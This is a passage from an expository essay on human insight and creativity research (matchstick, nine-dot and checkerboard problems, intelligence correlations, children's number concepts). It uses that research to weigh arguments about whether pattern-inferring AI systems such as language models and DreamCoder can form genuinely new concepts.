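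| I = II + II | I = III − II | Also change the plus sign | 155 s | 38 s |
| III = III + III | III = III = III | Accept an equation with nothing to calculate | 300 s (the limit) | 10 s |
| XI = III + III | VI = III + III | Take apart the X to make a V | 140 s | 42 s |

The researchers had predicted that a constraint would be harder to give up the more of the equation it affected. More than half of the students ran out of time on III = III + III. One example is enough to make this kind of restructuring routine, since the differences between the types disappeared on the second set, even though many students had learned the answer to the third type from the experimenter instead of solving it themselves.

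The nine-dot problem is harder to solve. Ormerod, MacGregor and colleagues (2022), in *Conceptual recoding of new ideas during and after solution of an insight*, put the typical success rate at under 5% after ten minutes. In earlier experiments, telling people to draw outside the square helped surprisingly little. Öllinger, Jones and Knoblich, in *The dynamics of search, impasse, and representational change provide a coherent explanation*, gave three groups hints of increasing strength and a fourth group no hint. The counts below follow from the odds ratios and test statistics they report.

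| Hint | Drew outside the square | Solved the problem |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 of 34 | 4 (12%) |
| Arrows in the dots showing the path | 10 of 34 | 9 (26%) |
| The same, with arrows marking the dot where three lines meet | 15 of 34 | 15 (44%) |
| The same, with two extra dots outside the square | 28 of 33 | 27 (82%) |

In the nine-dot puzzle, half of the people who drew lines outside the square without a hint still failed. Once lines can turn anywhere, the solver has to search among far more possible paths. Arrows given as a hint narrowed that search, and nearly everyone who had them and left the square succeeded. Solving the puzzle therefore requires both changing the frame and searching well inside the new one, so the success rate doesn't measure frame change alone.

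People can even remember the new frame and still fail to solve the problem. Ormerod and colleagues describe an earlier study of 40 people who said they had solved the nine-dot problem before. Sixteen couldn't solve it again in two 30-second attempts, although 13 of those 16 drew lines outside the square.

Ormerod and colleagues doubt that relaxing constraints explains much. They compared the usual four-line problem with a version that allows only three lines. Three long, slightly slanted lines are enough because the dots have some width and a line doesn't have to go through their centres. This version also requires turns on empty paper, and at much sharper angles, so it should be harder if such constraints are what hold people back. But 24 of 69 people solved it, compared with 9 of 67 for the four-line version. The researchers' explanation is that with three lines, people notice almost at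 once that they are falling short, then compare their failed attempts and find something to vary, such as line length or the angle between two lines. If this is right, people reach the new frame partly by finding a pattern in their own failures. The researchers acknowledge, however, that the three-line version might be easier just because it makes the dots look less like a square.

*Insight Problem Solving* (Batchelder and Alexander, 2012) includes another classic problem, the mutilated checkerboard. The solver has a 64-square chessboard with two diagonally opposite corner squares removed, and must decide whether 31 dominoes, each the size of two squares, can cover the remaining 62. Most people start placing dominoes in their heads, but there are far too many arrangements to check. The problem becomes easier when the solver thinks about colour. Every domino covers one black square and one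 white one. Opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other, and the dominoes can't cover them all.

In 1990, the psychologists Craig Kaplan and Herbert Simon reported that one student had worked on this problem for 18 hours without solving it. People solved it faster and with fewer hints when the squares were labeled alternately "bread" and "butter" than when they were blank. *Insight into the ten-penny problem* explains that Kaplan and Simon concluded that insight problems are ordinary problems with a huge or badly defined search space, where the solver needs to find out where to look.

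Relevant knowledge can help people solve an insight problem, much as a hint does. Bilalić, Graf and colleagues (2019), in *When the solution is on the doorstep*, found that chess players did better than other people on the mutilated checkerboard, but struggled about as much as the others with a coin puzzle where chess doesn't help. The chess players also had a weaker "aha!" feeling when they solved the checkerboard, presumably because they had less restructuring to do. So a high score on a single insight problem may reflect what a person already knows.

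### Insight and reasoning

Using many puzzles reduces the influence of any single one. In 2018, the psychologists Adam Chuderski and Jan Jastrzębski reported giving 318 adults 40 insight problems, four tests of fluid reasoning and 13 tests of working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. They then estimated what the tests of each kind had in common. Insight and reasoning shared about 85% of their variance, a correlation of 0.92. Working memory predicted 52% of the variance in insight, and its link with insight was the same for problems solved with a feeling of insight and those solved without one. Chuderski and Jastrzębski concluded that working memory leaves little about insight unexplained.

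Most earlier correlations were much lower, and measurement error is one reason. A person's score on a few puzzles depends partly on luck, which weakens its correlation with everything else. The *reliability* of a test is the share of the variance in its scores that isn't due to such error. The usual correction is:

corrected correlation = observed correlation ÷ √(reliability of the first test × reliability of the second)

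If two tests each had a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.92 between the abilities they measure would appear as 0.46, making the abilities look much more distinct than they are.

A correlation of 0.92 is strong evidence against a separate ability for insight that explains success on these puzzles. But the 40 problems were a broad mixture. They included remote associates, in which the solver looks for a word that goes with three others, as "cheese" goes with "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake". A person can solve these by searching memory, without changing how they see the problem. The nine-dot results also suggest that people need ordinary search even after restructuring, and good reasoners are better at that search. Batchelder and Alexander add that the solution to an insight problem typically uses only knowledge the solver already has, so the correlation is evidence about restructuring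 but hardly any evidence about concept creation.

There is also evidence that more mental control can hinder insight. In 2016, Marci DeCaro, Charles Van Stockum and Mareike Wieth reported that people with more working memory did worse on matchstick problems, perhaps because they persisted with complicated approaches. Chuderski and Jastrzębski disputed this and criticised the methods and small samples of many similar studies. In *The Relationship Between Working Memory and Insight Depends on Moderators* (2017), DeCaro, Van Stockum and Wieth replied that insight draws on both working memory and looser associations that need less control, and that the balance depends on the person, the problem and the situation.

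In 2005, Carlo Reverberi and colleagues gave matchstick problems to patients with frontal lobe damage. On problems like III = III + III, 82% of patients with damage to the outer side of the frontal lobes succeeded, compared with 43% of healthy people. This region is important for working memory and planning. The researchers think it also narrows the options a person considers, which usually helps but in this case excludes the answer. The groups were small and the advantage was confined to the hardest type of problem, so the study doesn't show that such patients are generally better at changing the frame. But it does show that success at changing the frame can rise when a system that supports reasoning is damaged, which would be odd if the two were one ability.

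### Intelligence and creativity

Tests of *divergent thinking* ask for many answers instead of one. A typical task is to think of unusual uses for a brick. *The Relationship between Intelligence and Divergent Thinking* (Gerwig, Miroshnik and colleagues, 2021) combined 849 correlations from 112 studies with 34,610 participants. The average correlation with intelligence was 0.25, so the two share only about 6% of their variance. A 2005 meta-analysis had found a correlation of 0.17. The increase comes entirely from correcting for measurement error, which alone raises the figure for studies up to 2004 from 0.19 to 0.26.

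The correlation also depends on how researchers run the test. It was higher, between 0.31 and 0.37, under the most favourable conditions, such as when they asked people to be creative and judged how original the answers were. It almost vanished when they presented the test as a game with no time limit, perhaps because intelligence matters less in a game or because some people didn't try very hard.

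The low average correlation doesn't prove that creativity and intelligence are separate, or that frame change and pattern inference are. Someone who lists 30 uses for a brick is still answering the question as the tester posed it. Some answers may require a person to stop seeing the brick as building material, but others, such as building a wall, a shed or a garage, don't. The insight problems in Chuderski and Jastrzębski's study are closer to frame change, and performance on them correlated far more strongly with reasoning.

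### Does intelligence stop mattering above 120?

According to the *threshold hypothesis*, intelligence helps creativity up to an IQ of about 120 but makes no difference beyond that. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Relationship between Divergent Thinking and Intelligence*, looked for such a point among 568 Chinese children aged 11 to 13. They found one at an IQ of about 109 for the number and variety of ideas, and at about 117 for originality. *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence* (2020) used three methods on two samples of adults and found no threshold with any method.

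Comparing correlations above and below an IQ of 120 can suggest a threshold where there is none. Suppose the correlation between IQ and creativity is 0.25 in the whole population, and an extra IQ point helps equally at every level. Among people with IQs above 120, the standard deviation of IQ is only about 6 points instead of 15. This narrower range lowers the correlation within the group to about 0.10, even though each IQ point still helps just as much. The 2005 meta-analysis found a smaller drop, from 0.24 below 120 to 0.20 above, which was not significant. Gerwig and colleagues didn't repeat the comparison, because a study whose participants average 125 may include many people below 120.

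Real achievements are a better guide to the upper range of ability than tests that ask people to list uses for a brick. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth has followed Americans who scored in the top 1% for their age on tests of mathematical or verbal reasoning at about 13. Decades later, those with the highest scores within that 1% had more patents and scientific publications than the rest. *Intelligence and Creativity in Problem Solving* likewise reports research that found a threshold for creative potential but not for creative achievement.

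An older study seems to suggest instead that the two abilities are separate, but it is weak evidence. In 1921, the psychologist Lewis Terman began following about 1,500 Californian children, most with IQs above 135. None of them won a Nobel Prize, but two boys whose scores were too low for the study, William Shockley and Luis Alvarez, later won the prize in physics. If one person in a million wins a scientific Nobel, and a very high IQ makes winning a hundred times more likely, we should still expect only 0.15 winners among 1,500 such people.

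Across the full range of test scores, intelligence predicts creative achievement only weakly. *How Is Intelligence Test Performance Associated with Creative Achievement?* (Karwowski, Czerwonka and colleagues, 2021) found an average correlation of 0.16 in 30 studies, with a stronger link in science than in the arts. Achievement also depends on interest, persistence, education and luck, so we should expect a low correlation even if intelligence is essential. *Relationship Between Intelligence and Creative Potential* describes an increasingly influential view that intelligence is necessary for creativity but not sufficient. That would fit a pattern in which few people with low scores produce highly creative work, while many with high scores never do. None of these studies isolates frame change, though, since most patents and papers extend what people in a field already do.

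### Why a correlation in people doesn't carry over to machines

Reasoning and restructuring could be separate abilities even if they correlate in people. The lengths of people's left and right legs correlate almost perfectly because the same genes and childhood shape both, but a person can break one leg without breaking the other. The two abilities could correlate for similar reasons, perhaps because both depend on working memory, schooling or a healthy brain. A machine has none of these common causes unless its builders or training supply something equivalent.

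Correlations also don't reveal the role of traits that barely vary between people. Suppose restructuring requires both good reasoning, which varies greatly, and a tendency to abandon an approach that keeps failing, which nearly everyone has to about the same degree. Reasoning would then account for almost all the differences in people's scores, and the tendency for almost none, although nobody could succeed without it. A machine that reasoned very well but lacked this tendency might never stop trying lines that stay inside the square in the nine-dot problem.

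Even if Chuderski and Jastrzębski are right about people, we can infer little from a machine's score on matrix items about whether it can restructure a problem. We could expect the best students in Carpenter, Just and Shell's study to be good at matchstick problems too, but the program that matched them could only solve matrices. Likewise, a machine that can't solve the nine-dot problem may still be better than any person at finding patterns.

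### Would most people fail?

If only people who create a concept that changes a field are intelligent, then Clausius was intelligent but nearly all the engineers who have used his concept of entropy are not. Few people would accept this, because a competent engineer is about as clear an example of intelligence as we have. By Carnap's criterion of similarity to ordinary use, this counts seriously against the definition.

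A defender can reply that the definition concerns an ability, and people may have abilities they seldom use. Most people never learn Finnish, but nearly all could have if they had grown up in Finland. This reply needs evidence, because without it we could credit anyone with any unused ability. The best evidence comes from childhood. In *The Origin of Concepts* (2009), the developmental psychologist Susan Carey argues that children build a concept of exact number that they didn't have at birth.

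Babies start with some sense of quantity. In one experiment by Carey and her colleagues, babies aged 10 to 12 months watched someone put crackers into two boxes, one at a time. The babies usually crawled to the box with three crackers rather than the one with two, but chose at random between two and four. They seem to keep track of individual objects, but only up to three. Babies also have a rough sense of larger amounts. At six months they can tell 16 dots from 8, but not 12 from 8. Neither ability lets them represent exactly seven.

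Many two-year-olds can recite the numbers up to ten without knowing what they mean. If an adult asks for one toy fish, the child hands over one, but if the adult asks for three or five, the child grabs a handful. Some months later the child understands "two", and later still "three". Then, usually between three and a half and four, the child can suddenly count out any number on the list. In Carey's account, the child has noticed that moving one word along the list corresponds to adding one object. The child can now use what was a meaningless string of words to represent numbers that neither of the earlier systems could.

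Not everyone accepts the last step. In 2012, Kathryn Davidson, Kortney Eng and David Barner reported that many children who can count out a set correctly don't yet know that adding one object to a box raises the total to the next number. These children may have learned a procedure first and understood it only gradually. The change would then be slower than Carey suggests, but the children would still gain a concept they had lacked. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued, more radically, that nobody can learn a concept they couldn't already express.

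If Carey is right, nearly everyone has acquired a radically new concept by the age of five, so a definition based on frame change doesn't have to exclude most of humanity. But children learn the counting list from adults, and it took many generations to develop. The Pirahã, an Amazonian people, speak a language without words for exact numbers. Pirahã adults can match the number of objects in a row they can see, but if an experimenter hides the objects, they are often only roughly right about larger sets. These adults are as intelligent as anyone else, so people evidently don't learn exact numbers just by looking at collections of things.

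This weakens Cao and Yang's example of a model that sees a few pictures and fails to form the concept of number. A child who saw only those pictures would probably fail too. A fair comparison would give the model what children get: a list of number words, adults who use it, and a year or two of practice.

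## Whether pattern inference can produce a new frame

If Carey is right about how children come to understand numbers, ordinary human minds can gain a concept they lacked. Several philosophers and AI researchers have argued that pattern inference alone could never produce such a concept. If they are right, a machine that only infers patterns will always work inside the frame its builders gave it, however well it scores on matrix items.

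Saying that a system "could never" do something can mean that the task is impossible in principle, that it is impractical, or only that the system lacks the ability now. A machine that only adds and subtracts whole numbers can never produce one half, however long it runs. A computer could find a random 40-character password by trying every combination, but it would take far longer than the age of the universe. A phone without a thermometer can't measure the temperature of a room, but the manufacturer could add one. People often treat an ability that today's systems lack as one that no system could have.

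### Hypotheses nobody has listed

In Bayesian updating, the standard account of learning from evidence, a learner starts with a list of hypotheses and gives them probabilities that add up to 1. When evidence comes in, the learner multiplies each probability by the chance of that evidence if the hypothesis is true, then rescales the results to add up to 1 again. A hypothesis that isn't on the list has no probability to multiply, so no evidence can make it more likely. If pattern inference at its best is Bayesian updating, it can't introduce a new hypothesis. Clark Glymour raised this difficulty in 1980, and philosophers now call it the *problem of new theories*.

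In *New Theory about Old Evidence*, Wenmackers and Romeijn (2016) imagine a food inspector who orders dishes at a restaurant and checks them for salmonella with test strips she trusts completely. In a slightly extended version of their example, she considers three hypotheses: the kitchen is clean and infects 1% of its dishes, it is careless and infects 20%, or it is filthy and infects 50%. She thinks all three are equally likely. She orders five dishes, and all of them test positive.

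| Hypothesis | Chance of five positives | Probability with three hypotheses | Probability with four hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean kitchen | 0.0000000001 | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| Careless kitchen | 0.00032 | 1.0% | 0.03% |
| Filthy kitchen | 0.03125 | 99.0% | 3.0% |
| Contaminated strips | 1 | – | 96.9% |

The inspector is now 99% sure that the kitchen is filthy. Then it occurs to her that the strips may be contaminated, in which case every dish would test positive. If she starts again with equal probabilities for all four hypotheses, the same five results make her 97% sure that the strips are contaminated. The updating rule played no part in her thinking of the new hypothesis.

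The 97% figure also depends on a starting probability that she chose after seeing the results. If she decides that contaminated strips are rare and gives them 1% and each kind of kitchen 33%, the final probabilities are about 49% for the strips and about 51% for the filthy kitchen.

In *The Problem of New Theories*, Aronowitz separates two questions that this example raises. The first is how the inspector should set her probabilities once she has thought of the strips. The second is how she came to think of them, and whether that was itself a kind of learning. Most proposed solutions answer only the first question.

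The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested in 1970 that a learner should always keep some probability for "something else", now called a *catch-all* hypothesis. A new hypothesis then takes its probability from the catch-all. But "something else" makes no definite prediction. Suppose the inspector had reserved 10% for it and divided the rest equally among the three kitchens. After five positives, its probability is 91% if it was certain to produce them and zero if it couldn't have. She can't tell which figure is right without knowing what the "something else" is.

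Wenmackers and Romeijn accept this and assign no numbers to the catch-all. The inspector can still calculate that a filthy kitchen is about 98 times as likely as a careless one, but she can't calculate the probability of either. All her conclusions depend on the assumption that the truth is on her current list.

Economists have studied how beliefs should change when people become aware of new possibilities. In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2013) propose that the old possibilities should keep their relative probabilities when new ones are added, as the remaining possibilities do when ordinary updating rules some out. The table follows this rule, since a filthy kitchen is about 98 times as likely as a careless one in both columns. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) also allow a discovery to rule out some old possibilities. Karni and Vierø (2014) model people who expect to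 discover things they can't yet imagine and choose accordingly.

Keeping the old ratios is sometimes a mistake, as the philosophers Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have argued. In Aronowitz's example, someone finds pears in the fridge and concludes that their roommate has probably been shopping. They then see that the pears still have leaves and realize for the first time that pears can come straight from a farm. The roommate always goes to a big supermarket, so the chance that she shopped should fall relative to the old alternative that nobody did. Steele and Stefánsson let any ratio change, but Aronowitz points out that a rule this flexible is hard to prove wrong.

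None of these rules produces a hypothesis. A learner that only updates a fixed list of hypotheses can never add one, but no real learner has to work that way. Even the inspector's best hypothesis gave her results only a 3% chance, which hinted that something was missing from her list. It was only a hint, because any particular sequence of 100 coin tosses is also extremely unlikely. If experience had taught her to suspect the instrument whenever a measurement is surprising, ordinary pattern inference could then have led her to suspect the strips. Aronowitz describes a similar idea from the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues, in which a learner knows some general forms that theories take, such as a family tree, and uses them to generate specific theories. The learner still has to get the general forms from somewhere.

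A more radical reply is to put every hypothesis on the list from the start, as Solomonoff did with computer programs. Glymour expected someone to say that "an ideal Bayesian would never suffer the embarrassment of a novel theory". He objected that we learn little from such an ideal about how scientists argue, and that a theory is more than its predictions. To a Bayesian, the theory of relativity and a complete table of its consequences are the same hypothesis, though only the theory explains anything. The second objection is weaker against Solomonoff's method, which gives far more weight to a short program that calculates the table's entries than to a long one that stores them.

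The more serious problem is the amount of computation required. Solomonoff's list includes everything a program can express, but finding a new theory is a practical problem for a learner with limited resources, because the learner can consider only a tiny part of the list and needs a good way of choosing which part.

### Fodor's argument against learning concepts

In *The Language of Thought* (1975), Fodor argued that nobody can learn a concept they couldn't already express. Suppose an experimenter teaches someone the word "dax" by showing them cards and saying which ones are daxes. The learner guesses that "dax" means red, then that it means square, and finally that it means red and square, which fits every card. To make that last guess, the learner must already have been able to think of something as red and square, so they have learned only which concept the word stands for.

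Fodor thought that all concept learning consists of making and testing guesses like these. If so, a learner can combine old concepts but can never learn to express anything that couldn't already be expressed with them. Any concept that isn't a combination of others must be innate or arise through some process other than learning, such as the growth of the brain.

Carey rejects the premise that learners must state a guess before they can test it. In her account, children learn the counting words as a meaningless list and work out the meanings later. Aronowitz describes this as a rough first attempt that the child builds from whatever the child already has and then corrects as evidence comes in.

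In 2006, the psychologists Lance Rips, Jennifer Asmuth and Amber Bloomfield objected that the child's evidence fits more than one number system. The rule that the next word means one more object also holds in a system that starts over after some large number, as clock hours do after 12. Nothing the child has counted rules out such a system, so the child may need more built-in knowledge than Carey describes.

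Fodor's conclusion may be less damaging than it sounds, because a language can express a concept that none of its users has thought of. A programming language with a few basic commands can express every computable function, including a test for prime numbers. If being able to express a concept were enough to possess it, every ordinary computer would have had the concept of a prime number before anyone programmed it. Cao and Yang's definition of a useful new concept avoids this result because it depends on what a solver can find with a limited search, rather than on what its language could express.

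The argument applies to people as much as to machines, so it can't show that people create concepts and machines don't. If Fodor was right, Clausius could express entropy before 1865 and only had to combine concepts he already had.

### Einstein's jump

In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), a researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that large language models (LLMs) lack abduction, a kind of inference that science needs. Zahavy takes the term from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who used a bag of beans to explain how abduction differs from deduction and induction. If we know that all the beans in a bag are white, we can *deduce* that any we take out will be white. If we take out many beans and they are all white, we can infer by *induction* that the rest are white too. If we find white beans on a table next to the bag, we may guess by *abduction* that they came from it, because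 that would explain what we see.

Zahavy's example is general relativity, Albert Einstein's theory of gravity. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance. This conflicts with Einstein's special theory of relativity, published in 1905, in which observers moving at different speeds disagree about which distant events are simultaneous. In 1907, while writing a review of the special theory, Einstein realized that a person falling off a roof would not feel their own weight, and that objects falling alongside would seem to float. He later called this the happiest thought of his life. He concluded that the effects of gravity and of acceleration are locally the same, which physicists call the *equivalence principle*.

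By 1912, Einstein expected gravity to bend light and slow down clocks. He and his friend Marcel Grossmann then turned to the mathematics of curved spaces. They found equations close to the right ones but rejected them because they mistakenly thought they didn't reduce to Newton's law for weak gravity. The theory they published in 1913 had complicated equations with no clear geometric meaning, and Einstein spent two years defending it before giving it up. In November 1915 he sent the Prussian Academy a new paper every week for four weeks, and the last contained the final equations.

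Zahavy argues that induction can't explain this discovery because Newton's theory had almost no known errors for Einstein to correct. Experiments had shown to about one part in a billion that objects of different materials fall at the same rate, as the theory requires. The one known anomaly was a slow turning of Mercury's orbit, which many astronomers had attributed to an unseen planet called Vulcan. Astronomers didn't confirm that gravity bends starlight until 1919. A system that learned by reducing its errors would have gained little by rebuilding physics, and might have added Vulcan instead.

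Einstein could not have deduced his starting principles either, because deduction only draws consequences from principles already supplied. Zahavy concludes that Einstein needed abduction, and that he achieved it by simulating a physical experience. Einstein imagined a physicist in a sealed box that accelerates steadily through empty space. Anything the physicist lets go of seems to fall, as it would on Earth. Zahavy considers language models structurally incapable of this step because they have no physical experience of falling. He grants that a model could probably derive general relativity if given Einstein's principles, and might even catch the mistake that Einstein and Grossmann made.

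The data mattered more than Zahavy acknowledges. Mercury's orbit turns 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) more per century than Newton's theory predicts. In 1913, Einstein and Michele Besso calculated that the theory Einstein had developed with Grossmann accounted for only 18 of those arcseconds. On 18 November 1915, Einstein announced that his new equations accounted for all 43. The discrepancy hadn't prompted his search for a new theory, but it helped him choose between these two.

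Newton's theory also left a regularity unexplained. It uses one kind of mass to determine how strongly gravity pulls on an object and another to determine how hard the object is to accelerate, and the two are always equal. This coincidence causes no error in the theory, but a system that looks for shorter descriptions would have reason to replace the two quantities with one. Zahavy anticipates this reply and says that Einstein's theory looked simple only afterwards, since he had to go through years of more complicated equations. That is a problem for a system that accepts a change only if it simplifies things immediately, but not for one that can keep working on a promising idea while it is still complicated.

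A contradiction between two theories can also act as an error, even if every observation fits. Zahavy agrees that an AI could find such contradictions, but points out that this isn't the same as knowing how to resolve them. For example, consistency with special relativity wasn't enough to lead to Einstein's theory of gravity. In 1912, the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström began to develop another theory of gravity that was also compatible with special relativity, but it wrongly predicted that gravity wouldn't bend light.

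According to Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, Zheng-Xin replied to Zahavy that Einstein's route to general relativity wasn't the only one. The physicist Richard Feynman later derived the same equations from special relativity and quantum field theory by assuming that a massless spin-2 particle carries gravity. Most of the work was deduction, but it relied on quantum field theory, which didn't exist in 1915, and Feynman knew which equations he was trying to reach. Physicists also commonly reject the simplest alternative, a spin-0 particle, because it wouldn't bend light, and in 1915 nobody had yet observed gravity doing so. Feynman's derivation proves that someone can reach general relativity without imagining a fall, but not that anyone could have done it his way in 1915.

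### Does the jump need a body?

Everyone knows what a fall feels like, but only Einstein drew this conclusion from it. Newton had proved in the *Principia* that if bodies all accelerate equally in the same direction, they move relative to one another as if they weren't accelerating. So a simulation based on Newton's laws would have shown Einstein the same floating objects. Einstein added the claim that falling freely is equivalent to floating without gravity for every physical process, including the movement of light. Imagining the fall may well have helped him, but the claim wasn't part of the experience.

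Amornbunchornvej's model of concept learning leads to a similar conclusion. In this model, a new concept has to reduce some existing error, and imagined cases can help by exposing an error that no real observation has revealed. But if a learner imagines a case using its current theory, the theory will fit that case perfectly, so the case will expose no error. An imagined case can expose an error only if it draws on something the theory leaves out.

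Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body*, accepts that physical experience is one way to reach a new hypothesis but denies that it is the only way. He focuses on *identity abduction*, the proposal that two structures from different fields are the same. A good diagram can reveal such a match to a reader who has no physical experience. For example, scientists in several fields draw a certain type of quantity as short lines without arrowheads, because the quantity is unchanged by half a turn. People with bodies developed these drawing conventions, but Farmer argues that a reader doesn't need a body to use them.

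Farmer's evidence is a single case from July 2026. Someone gave Claude Fable 5 a figure from a model of the lasting traces that gravitational waves leave behind, and told it to look for similar images on the web. It found maps that astronomers use to work out where matter is bending the light of distant galaxies. It proposed that the two subjects share the same mathematics and listed which parts correspond. Farmer reports that calculations support the match, but they came from the same workflow as the proposal. The idea for the search also came from a person, and Farmer doesn't claim that the match is new to science.

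If this case counts as abduction, it would refute the claim that every scientific abduction needs a body, but not the claim that Einstein's did. It may not count, because Farmer says his approach isn't meant to produce hypotheses about causes or mechanisms, and recognising that two known structures match is different from creating a concept that neither field had.

Balani and Panda offer a different counterexample. Late nineteenth-century physicists were trying to explain how much light a hot object emits at each frequency. Classical physics implied that the total energy would be infinite. In 1900, Max Planck proposed that matter exchanges energy with light only in units of size E = hν, where ν is the frequency and h is a constant. High-frequency light then requires large units, which are rarely available, so the total stays finite. Planck did this on paper, without simulating any physical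 experience.

In Balani and Panda's account, Planck had to act because existing theory predicted an infinite total energy, and he had no dataset to compress. Historians of physics such as Helge Kragh disagree. In October 1900, Planck found a formula to fit new measurements that contradicted the best earlier law. He introduced the energy units two months later, while trying to justify that formula. The infinite total seems to have played little part, and it wasn't called the "ultraviolet catastrophe" until 1911. Planck remains a good counterexample to the claim that embodied simulation is necessary. But the historians' version also favours pattern inference, because Planck reached the new concept from a formula he had already fitted to data.

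Balani and Panda think machines lack something more basic than a body, which is a physical penalty for being wrong. They propose that a system can generate a new axiom only if this penalty grows with the size of the error, so that a bad rule becomes harder and harder to keep. A language model with fixed weights uses about as much energy to produce a wrong word as a right one. Their evidence includes a model that was about as confident on tasks where it scored 17% as on tasks where it scored 100%.

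Poor confidence estimates are a weakness, but they don't show that a system can't propose a new axiom. Balani and Panda have no measurement of how Planck's errors affected him physically. They cite years of failed work and, for his colleague Ludwig Boltzmann, professional isolation. An AI agent that must keep working until its program passes a test also uses more computation when it is wrong, even though each word takes the same amount. Balani and Panda suggest building a system with the penalty for error they describe and checking whether its hypotheses improve, but they haven't done this.

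Zahavy suggests training AI in interactive simulated worlds, where it can act and see what happens. So even on his account, machines could have the ability that current language models lack. He also counts solving ARC-AGI puzzles as abduction, and AI systems now solve most of them. That leaves embodied simulation as the only difference between Einstein and AI in his argument, and it is the part with the least support.

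### More than one kind of jump

Zahavy treats the jump as one ability, but *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* (Shi, Li and Hernández-Lobato, 2026) divides it into four steps. The paper reports that models can already abandon a default answer when people supply the constraints and the form of the answer. This is less than Einstein did, because he had to find the constraints himself.

In *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, Gangloff (2026) divides the jump differently, based on how mathematicians have arrived at new ideas.

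| Route | Example | What someone had to add |
|---|---|---|
| Formalising a practice | Alan Turing's account of computing, modelled on a clerk who follows written rules | The clerk's work as a mathematical object |
| Borrowing from science | Andrey Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai's use of entropy to tell abstract systems apart | A version of entropy that doesn't depend on physics |
| Solving a stubborn problem | Évariste Galois's explanation of which equations have a solution by formula | The concept of a group |
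| Connecting distant fields | A link between two ways of describing knots, which a machine-learning model helped to find | A theorem that explains the link |

Gangloff thinks success on one route is little evidence of success on the others. Current systems do well when someone has already specified the kind of object to look for. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, for example, has found better ways to multiply matrices (tables of numbers). In research on knots, a model detected a strong correlation between quantities that mathematicians could already calculate, and people then worked out why it held. Turing faced a harder task, because nobody had told him to look for a mathematical definition of what a clerk does.

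Gangloff's explanation is that current models recombine moves they have learned. He argues that if this is right, they can't reach a new kind of object however long they search, because a longer search only covers the same kinds more thoroughly. He calls this a bet rather than a proof. He would lose the bet if a system proposed a new category of object that later turned out to be valuable. In August 2026, he knew of no such case.

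The argument that a system limited to recombination cannot produce a new frame is weak, because Gangloff also accepts that every new definition is built from existing pieces. For example, a group is a set with one operation that obeys a few simple rules. Any system that can recombine the language of sets and operations could write this definition down, along with countless useless ones. Galois had a reason to pick out this combination. A machine without such a reason would have to search through an enormous number of combinations, which makes the discovery impractical but not impossible.

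### Possibilities no one can list in advance

Some writers argue that the limits apply to every algorithm, including those not yet invented. In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman give the example of a screwdriver, which can drive a screw, open a tin of paint, wedge a door or scrape putty off a window. Its uses depend on what someone wants and what else is around, so nobody can list them all or deduce the next use from the known ones. They argue that an algorithm can work only with possibilities that its programmers defined in advance, and conclude that living things, which find new uses all the time, must be doing something that no algorithm can.

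Nobody can list every use of a screwdriver, but an algorithm doesn't need such a list to find a use. A short program can generate whole numbers for as long as it runs, although nobody could write them all down. A program connected to the physical world can also try things and keep what works, even if nobody foresaw the result.

In an experiment published in 2002, for example, Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a program that repeatedly changed the connections in a real electronic circuit and kept the versions that came closest to producing a steady oscillation. Some of the successful circuits generated no oscillation of their own but worked as radios, which nobody had listed as a possible use of the board. They picked up a signal from a nearby computer, with tracks on the circuit board serving as an aerial.

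Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could reply that people had still chosen the goal. They hold that only living things have goals of their own, because an organism must keep itself alive. This may be an important difference between organisms and machines, but it concerns who sets the standard of success. A machine that takes its goals from people could still discover uses that those people never imagined.

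Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith reach a similar conclusion from the mathematics of complex systems. In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), they argue that a computer can only run mathematical models, and that a machine with human-level intelligence would need an adequate model of the system that produces human intelligence. They believe nobody can adequately model a complex system whose parts keep changing and whose behaviour depends on context and history, so they consider human-level machine intelligence impossible.

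The weakest premise is that a machine must model the human mind to match its abilities. Engineers built aeroplanes without an accurate model of a bird. Programs beat Go champions even though nobody can predict which moves a particular champion will play. Even when the aim is to imitate a complex system, producing typical behaviour is much easier than predicting exactly what will happen. Computer models produce realistic storms, but nobody can forecast the weather in London for a given day next year.

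Landgrebe and Smith also argued that machines would never master human conversation. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people who chatted for five minutes with both a person and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Landgrebe and Smith could demand a much longer conversation, but the result shows that a machine can produce a good deal of complex human behaviour without an exact model of the brain.

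People can change the frame, and people are physical systems. Anyone who argues that no algorithm can do the same must therefore show either that some physical process in the brain can't be computed, even approximately, or that computing it wouldn't reproduce the ability. Neither possibility is absurd, but both need evidence from outside the argument, and nobody has identified such a process.

### Programs that add to their own concepts

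DreamCoder, a program that Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2021, shows how pattern inference can produce new concepts in practice. They gave it sets of small programming tasks, each made up of a few examples, such as jumbled lists and their sorted versions. The program then works in a cycle.

1. It searches for short programs that solve the tasks, with a neural network suggesting which pieces to try.
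2. It rewrites its solutions in equivalent forms and looks for parts that several of them share. If storing a shared part as a new function would shorten the library and the solutions taken together, it adds the function.
3. It trains the neural network on its past solutions, and on practice tasks that it creates by running random programs written with the new library.

One version started with basic commands for handling lists. It first built a function that keeps only the items meeting some condition. It used that function to build one that finds the largest item, and then built another that finds the nth largest. With these in its library, it learned to sort a list by finding the nth largest item for each n in turn. The researchers estimated that blind search using only the original commands would take far longer than the age of the universe to find the same program.

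Ellis and colleagues also tested DreamCoder on 60 formulas from physics. It first built functions for working with vectors (quantities with a direction). It then built a general pattern for forces that weaken with the square of the distance, which it could use for both gravity and the force between electric charges. It learned most of the formulas this way.

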